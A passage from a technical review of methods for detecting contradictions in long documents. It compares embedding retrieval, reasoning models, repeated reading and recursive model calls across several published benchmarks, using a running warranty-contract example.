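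A small model embeds each number together with its table, and a filter keeps the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. A larger model then judges those pairs. The system found 87% of the matching pairs that annotators had marked in auditor's reports, 88% in share prospectuses and 92% in annual reports. Matching pairs that the filter discarded count as misses. In a sample of 1,000 pairs from the judging step, the larger model recognised 93% of the matches, which suggests that the filter kept roughly 93% to 98% of all matching pairs.

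The filter also reduced the time to process a document to 41 seconds on four graphics cards, from an estimated 12.9 days if the larger model had judged every pair.

Pang and colleagues measured how well the system matched numbers, most of which presumably agreed. They hid the numbers from the larger model so that it couldn't rely on equal values, but the embedding model received them. Two mentions of the same fact may therefore have similar vectors partly because their numbers are equal. In a real error the numbers differ, so the filter might lose more pairs.

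### Similar statements usually agree

A statement's nearest neighbours often repeat it. "The warranty lasts 24 months" and "The seller covers defects for two years" both contradict "The warranty lasts 12 months", but they agree with each other. An embedding model that gives contradictory statements similar vectors will therefore tend to do the same for agreeing ones.

Repeated statements can push a contradicting passage off the list of nearest neighbours. Suppose the contract mentions the 24-month warranty in 15 places. The ten nearest neighbours of the clause on page 3 may then all be other mentions of that warranty, in which case a targeted check starting from that clause misses the 12-month clause. An open search may still find the contradiction, because it also looks up the neighbours of the 12-month clause, which are probably 24-month clauses.

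Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SparseCL*, trained embedding models to separate contradictions from repetitions. Their idea was that two contradictory statements agree on most things and differ sharply on a few, so their vectors should differ in only a few entries. They measured this with the Hoyer formula. If v is the difference between two vectors with d entries each, then

Hoyer(v) = (√d − (|v₁| + … + |v_d|) / √(v₁² + … + v_d²)) / (√d − 1).

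If two four-entry vectors differ by (2, 0, 0, 0), the measure is (2 − 2/2)/(2 − 1) = 1, because the whole difference is in one entry. If they differ by (1, 1, 1, 1), it is (2 − 4/2)/(2 − 1) = 0, because the difference is spread evenly. The vectors are the same distance apart in both cases, but only the first pair counts as a likely contradiction. The final score adds a multiple of this measure to the ordinary cosine.

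To test the method, the researchers had GPT-4 write three paraphrases and three contradictions of each passage in two datasets. They then searched for the contradictions, using a paraphrase as the query, and scored the results by nDCG@10, which is 1 if the right passages are at the top of the list and 0 if none is in the top ten. For one embedding model, the new measure raised the score from 0.60 to 0.95 on the first dataset and from 0.60 to 0.98 on the second. On arguments and counter-arguments that people had written for a debating website, the score rose less, from 0.73 to 0.80.

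Ordinary similarity search could still have found the contradictions despite its low scores. A search that ranks the two other paraphrases first and the three contradictions right after them scores 0.62, close to what the researchers measured, and with k = 10 it would pass all three contradictions to the judge. The new measure should help more when a text repeats itself often. As Xu and colleagues added up to three paraphrases of each debate argument, the score of a similarity search fell from 0.47 to 0.23, while the version with the new measure stayed at 0.62.

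Many of GPT-4's contradictions were also blatant. One described ice hockey as a non-contact sport played on grass with a soft leather ball. Subtler conflicts may be harder to separate from repetitions. To save time, the program computed the new score only for the passages ranked highest by ordinary similarity, typically the first 1,000, so it could still miss a contradiction that bore little resemblance to the query.

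Newer embedding models also tend to rank passages that agree with the query above those that contradict it. *MRMR* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gave search systems a photo and four descriptions, three accurate and one wrong, for example because it said there was no keyboard on the table when there was one. The task was to rank the wrong description first. Qwen3-Embedding, the best system overall on the benchmark, succeeded in 12% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. A system that ranks by similarity tends to put the accurate descriptions first, which would explain a result below chance.

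In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited documents to support the opposite of a claim, leaving the rest of the text unchanged, and compared the search scores of the original and edited versions. Two embedding models gave both versions almost equal scores, and scored the original higher in 56% and 52% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. BM25, an older method that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight, scored the original higher in 69% of pairs, and in 84% when the edit changed less than 2% of the document.

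This is a serious weakness in a system that looks for documents supporting a claim. It matters less for finding candidate pairs, because a contradictory passage that scores as high as an agreeing one will also reach the judge. BM25's preference doesn't show that it handles negation better, because the edits may have removed words that the query contained.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Abrishamchian and colleagues included SparseCL in their comparisons, so their results don't show whether newer embedding models outperform it.

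*Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that word matching worked better than an elaborate embedding search for finding biomedical studies that contradict a given sentence. On a measure that equals 1 if the first correct result is always at the top of the list, the embedding search scored 0.023 and the word-matching system, BM25, scored 0.750. Embeddings did not always fail, since filtering their results improved the detection of contradictions, though it also meant finding fewer supporting studies.

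The BM25 system takes 1,000 documents, keeps only sentences that contain one of 23 negation patterns, such as "no evidence of", and passes them to an NLI model. This filter suits medical studies that report finding no effect, but it would discard both warranty clauses because neither contains a negation.

### Contradictions that similarity misses

Embeddings handle differences in vocabulary better than word lists do. A clause under which the seller "will repair defects free of charge for one year" has a similar meaning to one about a 12-month warranty, so the two should get similar vectors. Cases are harder when a reader has to work out the connection. One clause might require the machine to run without interruption, while another requires the operator to switch off its cooling unit every night. They conflict only if the machine can't run without cooling.

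Zhang and colleagues tested retrieval of this kind with descriptions of cases that broke a rule. The system had to find the violated rule among 700 passages from a rulebook for designing racing cars in one set, and among 796 passages from driving handbooks in another. Qwen3-Embedding again did best, with nDCG@10 scores of 0.68 and 0.54. It averaged 0.68 on questions about general expert knowledge, even though it had to search 26,223 documents.

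A shared subject helped systems find the conflicting rule even when they had not worked out the conflict, since a case about driving speed matches a rule about speed limits. In one failure, the case involved a car crossing a lane marking in a tunnel, and an embedding model ranked a passage that also showed cars, tunnels and lane markings above the one with the rule "Stay in lane". Many of the cases included images, which another model, Qwen3-Embedding, received only as written captions, so missing details in the captions may explain some of its errors.

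Contradictions that need a third statement cause a different problem, because retrieval may find all the relevant passages and the judge may still find no contradiction in any pair. The conditional contradictions in Gokul and colleagues' test are of this type. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. One article dates the first decipherable sentence in Egyptian to the 28th century BC. Another dates it to the 28th or 27th century and says it appears on a seal impression from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen. A third dates the seal impression to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century. The second and third articles contradict the first only when combined.

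A judge can catch such cases if it receives a statement together with all its neighbours. A system can also search again using what it has just found, for instance by looking up the tomb. Semnani and colleagues compared a judge that received 20 retrieved passages at once with one that received them one at a time, and found little difference overall. But readers had to infer only 2.7% of the contradictions in their dataset indirectly, so the comparison is weak evidence about contradictions of this type.

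Wrong totals are even harder to detect through retrieval. In the school enrolment table from FIND, the stated total was wrong, but no single row contradicts it. If the table has 40 rows, a search with k = 10 retrieves at most a quarter of them, and a judge needs every row to check the sum. The system that Pang and colleagues built wouldn't detect this error either, because it only compares figures that should be identical. A program that adds up each column would catch it without any retrieval.

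Finally, a statement may not name its own subject. Under the heading "Warranty", page 180 might say only "It expires after 12 months." The vector for that sentence contains nothing about a warranty, so its nearest neighbours may be clauses about insurance or passwords. Semnani and colleagues address this by rewriting each statement so that it makes sense alone. Pang and colleagues instead embed it together with the whole table, the chapter title and nearby text.

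Rewriting can create false contradictions if the subject remains ambiguous. A model extracted Jonathan Browning's birth year, 1859, from an article about the gunmaker John Browning. Another article says the gunmaker Jonathan Browning was born in 1805. The first Jonathan was John's half-brother and the second was his father. Semnani and colleagues found that all the systems they tested often confused people or things with the same name.

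### What the reported recall covers

Recall can be high despite these losses if it is calculated only over pairs that the system retrieved. The figures from Pang and colleagues don't have this problem because annotators marked the matching pairs in each document. The problem is harder to avoid in tests on real contradictions, since nobody knows how many a large collection contains.

*LegalWiz*, an intermediate case, generated 50 legal documents and planted contradictions in many of them, either within one document or between two. For each sentence, its system retrieves the five most similar sentences. It ignores numbers, bullet points and sentences of fewer than ten words, so it would not compare "The warranty lasts 12 months" with anything.

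An NLI model then classifies the remaining pairs. GPT-4o checks those that the NLI model labels as contradictions or classifies with low confidence. If the two models disagree, the label with the higher confidence is used. For example, if the NLI model labels a pair as a contradiction with a confidence of 0.9 and GPT-4o labels it as not a contradiction with 0.8, the combined score is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 0.53. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the pair counts as a contradiction.

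| Judge | Within a document: precision | Recall | Between documents: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 37% | 82% | 16% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 76% | 32% | 88% |
| Both combined | 90% | 90% | 66% | 77% |

Between documents, the combination doubled GPT-4o's precision but lost some of the contradictions that GPT-4o had found alone.

The test set consisted of the planted contradictions and every pair that at least one of the three judges had reported. Planted contradictions that the filter discarded could therefore count as misses. The documents also contained some unplanned contradictions, but the test set left out any that all three judges missed, so those could not count as misses. The paper doesn't report the filter's own recall.

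Semnani and colleagues looked for existing contradictions in the English Wikipedia. Their system, CLAIRE, takes one fact at a time and alternates between searching for relevant passages and judging them, for up to ten steps. In a random sample of 700 facts, it flagged 44 as possibly contradictory, and people confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample. The researchers call this a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed other contradictions.

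The WikiCollide test set was drawn from 89,300 facts in important articles. Checking them all by hand would have been too expensive, so a simple system first searched for passages that might contradict each fact, and GPT-4o mini judged the results. Only 1,880 facts passed this filter. Annotators then checked whether each fact faithfully reflected its source paragraph and discarded about half, leaving 955. Of these, 331 were contradictory.

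On the test half of WikiCollide, CLAIRE's accuracy was 69.3% and its F1 score was 69.6. These figures imply that it found about 86% of the contradictory facts, with a precision just under 60%. But the only contradictions in the test were ones that a similar search had already found, so the 86% doesn't account for those that retrieval missed.

The filter may have removed many contradictions. If 3.3% of the 89,300 facts were contradictory, there would be about 2,900, or nearly nine times as many as the final dataset contains. The comparison is rough, because important articles may contain fewer errors than others and the annotators also discarded facts. The researchers call the filter's recall high but don't report a figure.

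Even so, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies with CLAIRE than with other tools in the same amount of time. The researchers had noticed that people are generally good at confirming a contradiction but slow to find the page that contains it, and retrieval does that search for them.

### Retrieval compared with the full text

*TWIST* (Panda, 2026) compares retrieval with giving a model the whole text. In its targeted check, a system has access to a conversation of 369 to 689 turns and receives a draft message to one of the speakers. It must decide whether the draft contradicts what that speaker said and cite the relevant turns.

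The test has 38 contradictions, 61 ordinary harmless drafts and 62 harmless drafts that resemble contradictions. In one contradiction, the draft wished the recipient luck in next week's marathon, although the recipient had mentioned a knee injury. A harmless draft that resembles a contradiction might praise someone for still being committed to a plan, when the conversation confirms that they are.

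The table shows recall and specificity, which is the share of harmless cases that a system leaves unflagged. The specificity figures cover only the look-alikes. MindTwin, the company that developed the benchmark, also makes the memory system, which uses GPT-4o internally.

| What the model received | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o specificity | Claude recall | Claude specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the draft | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
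| The draft, through MindTwin's memory system | 0.42 | 0.98 | – | – |
| The draft and retrieved passages | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| The draft and the full conversation | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| The draft and only the relevant turns | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With GPT-4o, plain retrieval found nearly all the contradictions but wrongly flagged 43% of the look-alikes. The memory system flagged almost no look-alikes but missed more than half of the contradictions. GPT-4o did no better with the full conversation than with retrieval, but Claude did, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. Claude wrongly flagged half of the look-alikes when it received only the relevant turns, so the surrounding conversation seems to have helped it recognise harmless drafts.

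The high recall of plain retrieval is partly misleading. With plain retrieval, GPT-4o flagged 97% of the contradictions but cited a correct turn among its first three for only 55% of them. Claude cited a correct turn among its first three for 50% with retrieval and 84% with the full conversation. When the models received the relevant turns directly, they cited them correctly at least 97% of the time. In many cases, then, retrieval probably missed the contradicting turn and the model flagged the draft for another reason.

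The first row of the table suggests one such reason. GPT-4o flagged 71% of the contradictory drafts without seeing the conversation, so it must have detected something in their wording. GPT-4o had also written the drafts, and Panda acknowledges that a system based on the same model may share its blind spots.

Panda also warns against attributing the differences to the memory systems alone, because the three main GPT-4o setups also differ in their prompts, the number and structure of their calls, and their evidence format. Results also varied when the systems processed the same conversations again. The memory system's recall ranged from 0.32 to 0.42 over three runs, and the specificity of plain retrieval with GPT-4o ranged from 0.42 to 0.57.

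The choice of test cases probably favoured retrieval. Each contradiction had to be clear from the cited turns alone, and annotation removed 36 of the original 74, many because the evidence didn't make sense without its context. The test therefore contains few statements whose subject is named elsewhere, which are among the hardest for retrieval to find.

Even so, retrieval did worse in longer conversations. With Gemini as the judge, recall fell from 0.84 in conversations of fewer than 620 turns to 0.62 in longer ones. When Claude was given the full conversation, its recall rose from 0.92 to 1.00. The longer conversations contained only 13 contradictions, so neither change is reliable, but one would expect retrieval to do worse if more turns on similar subjects compete for the same few places in the results.

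## Do longer reasoning and repeated reading recover what was missed?

A model that writes out its reasoning can bring distant statements together by itself. If it copies the 24-month clause from page 3 into its notes and then the 12-month clause from page 180, the copies are a few dozen tokens apart, and the model can draw on both in everything it writes afterwards. It can also assess one clause at a time, recording each result before moving on to the next.

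The model still has to select what to copy, which is hard in an open search. A model that noted each of the contract's 2,000 statements in ten tokens would write 20,000 tokens of notes, which it would then have to search.

### Reasoning models on short inputs

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, flag far more contradictions in short inputs than most other models. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, GPT-4o pointed out 15% of the inconsistencies and o4-mini, a reasoning model, pointed out 99% in a test with 20 objects on a fictional map and 20 statements about how far apart they were. If B is 5 units east of A and C is 3 units east of B, then C is 8 units east of A, and a statement that puts it 6 units east is a contradiction. To notice this, a model has to add up distances along a chain of statements, which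 is much easier in writing.

Other reasoning models did worse than o4-mini. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 58% of the inconsistencies, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but not the same reasoning training. The prompts for map questions asked for a step-by-step analysis, so GPT-4o probably wrote out some steps too, but they didn't help it much.

At 20 tokens a statement, the whole input would be about 400 tokens, less than a page of the warranty contract. The prompt also included an instruction to answer "INCONSISTENT" if the information was contradictory. The success rates were measured only on contradictory inputs, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. The number of questions, 380, is also the number of ordered pairs among 20 objects (20 × 19), so the questions may all concern a single map.

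Islam and colleagues found a similar divide with their chains of if-then rules. When a statement contradicted the chain, models without reasoning training, including some with 24 to 27 billion parameters, almost never gave the expected answer, while reasoning models sometimes did. Most models could follow a consistent chain of up to 128 rules, so the five-rule chain wasn't too long for them. But the researchers gave the models without reasoning training room for only a short answer, so the results partly reflect whether a model could write out its working.

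### Checking every item

Whether a model covers every item matters more than how much it writes. *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with lists of number pairs and fictional student résumés. In one kind of task, a model had to find the one item within a range, such as the student with a grade average between 2.25 and 2.58. In the other, it had to find every item that matched a condition, such as all graduates of one university.

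Without written reasoning, GPT-4o found the number pair in the right range 97% of the time in a list of four, 38% in a list of 100 and 5% in a list of 1,000, which had only about 10,000 tokens. In a list three times as long, it could still find the key that went with a given number every time, so length alone didn't cause the failure.

The researchers then tried four prompts on lists of 100 items, which came to about 1,000 tokens for the number pairs and 6,000 for the résumés:

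| Prompt | One pair in a range | All 20 matching pairs | One student in a range | All 10 matching students | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 38% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 12 |
| Think step by step, but don't check each item | 47% | 52% | 37% | 10% | 340 |
| Check each item | 100% | 90% | 100% | 20% | 1,500 |
| Check each item and keep a list of matches | 100% | 92% | 100% | 90% | 1,700 |

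General reasoning helped little, but the step-by-step prompt told GPT-4o not to go through the items one by one. The result doesn't show how the model would have done with a method of its own choice.

An answer counted as correct only if it listed every match and nothing else. When GPT-4o had to find ten students and answered directly, 75% of its lists contained only correct names but left some out. Models often show the same high precision and low recall when they search for contradictions.

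Yu and colleagues estimate that a reliable answer takes at least

N + (n² + n)/2

steps, where N is the number of items and n the number of matches. The model needs N steps to judge each item once. It also rewrites its list of matches each time it adds one, which takes 1 + 2 + … + n steps. With 100 students and ten matches, that makes 100 + 55 = 155 steps.

Checking the contract against the 24-month clause is like the search for one student in a range, because the model can compare each clause with that one and note whether they conflict. GPT-4o wrote about 15 tokens per item, so checking 2,000 clauses would take 30,000 tokens. Judging all 1,999,000 pairs of clauses in an open search would take about 30 million tokens, or 250 times the length of the contract. To judge fewer pairs, a model would have to group the clauses by subject first, and it would then miss contradictions between clauses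 in different groups.

These estimates assume that a model can check 2,000 items without skipping any, but the researchers tried these prompts only on lists of 100. Deciding whether a number is in a range is also simpler than deciding whether two clauses conflict.

### Reading the text again

A model can also read the same text more than once. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* compares several ways of doing this on *CONTRADOC*, whose documents average about 38 sentences.

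The researchers' own method, redact-and-retry, works as follows:

1. The model reads the document, answers whether it contradicts itself and quotes the contradictory sentences.
2. If the answer is yes, a program deletes those sentences and the model reads what remains.
3. This repeats until the model finds no further contradiction.
4. In one version, the model then receives all the quoted sentences without the document and picks those it considers inconsistent. It has to keep at least one.

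The researchers compared this with a single reading and two older methods. In voting, the model reads the document several times and takes the majority answer on whether it contains a contradiction. In self-criticism, the model reviews its first answer and changes that answer unless the model is very confident. The table gives the results for GPT-4o. Recall and precision are calculated over whole documents, and the last column covers contradictory documents that the model flagged.

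| Method | Recall | Precision | Planted sentence quoted | Sentences quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 76% | 64% | 54% | 2.1 |
| Voting | 79% | 72% | 56% | 3.0 |
| Self-criticism | 67% | 82% | 49% | 2.1 |
| Redact-and-retry | 76% | 64% | 63% | 6.4 |
| Redact-and-retry with final selection | 76% | 64% | 57% | 2.3 |

Redact-and-retry can't change recall or precision, because the first reading decides whether a document counts as contradictory. If the model answers "no", it never reads the document again, so GPT-4o had no second chance to catch the 24% of contradictory documents it missed.

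Rereading did help GPT-4o find the right sentence in documents it had already flagged. It quoted the planted sentence in 63% of the contradictory documents, up from 54%, although it also quoted three times as many sentences. Picking the additional sentences at random would have raised the figure by only about three points, so most of the gain seems real. Only about a third of the gain remained after the final selection of sentences, and none remained with the weaker model Llama 3.2 90B.

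GPT-4o also wrongly flagged 40% of the clean documents, and redact-and-retry raised the average number of sentences it quoted from each flagged document from 2.2 to 6.4. A person checking these reports would have nearly three times as many harmless sentences to dismiss.

Self-criticism made GPT-4o and Llama more cautious. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 14% of the clean documents instead of 40%, but missed more of the contradictory ones. Llama wrongly flagged 12% of the clean documents instead of 25%, but its recall fell from 62% to 27%. Voting improved GPT-4o's recall and precision, but it lowered Llama's precision from 70% to 64% and hardly changed its recall.

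Rereading was most useful when a document contained more than one contradiction. The researchers joined documents in pairs to make 224 texts with two planted sentences each. After a single reading, GPT-4o flagged 88% of these texts but never quoted both planted sentences. It quoted about two sentences per text, probably the two sides of one contradiction. With redact-and-retry, it quoted both planted sentences in 35% of the texts, but it also quoted more sentences overall, an average of 7.9 per text. The final selection cut this to 2.5 sentences but kept both planted ones in only 5% of the texts.

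This suggests that some contradictions go unreported because the model stops after the first one, and that a second reading can recover them. The joined texts averaged 76 sentences, or about eight pages of the contract at ten statements a page, so the effect in much longer texts is unknown.

### Combining several readings

The rule for combining the readings determines whether more of them mainly add recall or precision. Suppose a model notices a certain contradiction in 30% of its readings and makes a certain false report in 10%. If it reads the text five times and the readings are independent, the chances that each report survives are:

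| Rule | Real contradiction | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Keep anything that at least one reading reports | 83% | 41% |
| Keep only what at least three readings report | 16% | 1% |

A majority vote across repeated readings removes nearly all the false reports. But if the model notices a contradiction in only 30% of readings, the vote is even less likely to report it than a single reading is. Keeping every report recovers such contradictions, though someone then has to sort out the false ones.

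Real readings aren't independent, and the repeated reviews in Teo and colleagues' test often missed the same contradictions. Redact-and-retry partly avoids this by changing the text between readings, so that the model can't report the same sentences again. However, deleting a sentence can remove one side of another contradiction. If the 24-month clause conflicts with two other clauses and the model reports only one conflict before the clause is deleted, the next reading can't find the other.

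### Models that call themselves on parts of the text

Reasoning models still do worse as texts get longer. *Oolong* (2025) tests how well models classify many entries in a text and combine the results. On its artificial texts, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 91 at 8,000 tokens to 62 at 128,000, and GPT-5's fell from 86 to 46.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep the text out of the model's context. A program stores the text as a variable, and the model at first receives only basic information, such as the text's length and a short opening passage. The model then writes code to search the text, split it and send pieces to other model calls. The program also stores the answers from those calls, so the model can use them in further code without having to read them all.

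The test used OOLONG-Pairs, a set of 20 questions about texts of 32,000 tokens. Each answer is a list of pairs of entries that meet some condition, so the work grows with the number of pairs, as it does in an open search for contradictions. The table shows the F1 scores and the average cost per question.

| Method | GPT-5 | Cost | Qwen3-Coder | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the text directly | 0.1 | $0.16 | 0.1 | $0.05 |
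| Code, but no further model calls | 43.9 | $0.69 | 17.3 | $1.77 |
| Code and model calls on parts of the text | 58.0 | $0.33 | 23.1 | $1.02 |
| Two levels of calls | 65.5 | $0.33 | 19.0 | $1.61 |
| Three levels of calls | 76.0 | $0.39 | 21.1 | $1.67 |

With two or three levels of calls, a model that receives part of the text can itself write code and call other models. GPT-5 improved with each level, at about twice the cost of reading the text directly. Qwen3-Coder gained less, and its cost rose at least twentyfold. It often made errors in its code, and additional levels passed these errors on.

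The gain for contradictions could be much smaller. In OOLONG-Pairs, a model can classify each entry separately, and code can then form the pairs. The same method works for the warranty if the model turns each clause into a record such as "machine, warranty, 24 months", because a program can look for records that differ only in the last part. It doesn't work for clauses that conflict only by implication. The answers in OOLONG-Pairs can also be very long lists, which a model must write out if it doesn't use code to assemble them. GPT-5's score of 0.1 may partly reflect the difficulty of writing such lists, which hardly arises when a text contains only a few contradictions.

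More calls can also make a capable model worse. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the method on the original OOLONG task. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0% to 42.1% with one level of calls, then fell to 33.7% with two. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% reading the text directly, but 60.0% with one level and 55.0% with two, because the extra calls introduced formatting errors and redundant loops.

### Fifteen contradictions among 700 memos

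Pham and colleagues apply these methods to contradictions in their memo test, where a model has to name all 15 conflicting memos out of 700 and no others. The researchers gave GPT-5.6-sol, set to high reasoning effort, all the memos at once and also ran it inside several programs that let it search files, run code or call other models.

GPT-5.6-sol named the exact set in 44% of cases when it read the collection directly, at a cost of $1.17 per case. When run as a recursive language model, it succeeded in 92% of cases, at $7.23 per case. With mini-swe-agent, a simple program that gives a model access to files and a command line, it succeeded in every case at $0.58 per case, about half the cost of reading directly.

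The most likely reason is that GPT-5.6-sol could organise the statements with code. Pham and colleagues describe an efficient strategy in which a model reads the memos once, stores their statements in a table or graph and works out what follows from each pair of facts. The model would then find the clash in the timetable of Ms. Lee, the algebra teacher. A model that instead searches separately for evidence about each suspicious memo has to read the same memos repeatedly and can still miss the conflict.

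GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in only 10% of cases with OpenCode, another program of this kind, so access to files and code wasn't enough by itself. The memos are also unusually easy to put in a table, because they describe relationships between named people and things. Contract clauses with exceptions and conditions would be harder to put in one.

The strict scoring may make direct reading look worse than it is. A model that finds each conflicting memo 95% of the time, independently, and makes no false reports would name all 15 in only 46% of cases. Direct reading could therefore have high recall despite its 44% score, and in many collections the other methods may have found only one or two memos that it missed.

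### Texts of more than 100,000 tokens

No published study seems to have tested whether longer reasoning or repeated reading helps a current frontier model find contradictions in texts longer than 100,000 tokens. Each collection of memos has 2,500 statements, or about 50,000 tokens if a statement averages 20 tokens, which is less than half the length of the warranty contract.

The tests that cover contradictions in longer texts don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Wan and Chen's contradictions were so obvious that the model found them all. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, still missed 57% of the inconsistencies planted in FIND's bond disclosures. *LongBench Pro*, by Chen and colleagues, has so few documents for this task at each length that even a large benefit from reasoning could be hard to distinguish from chance.
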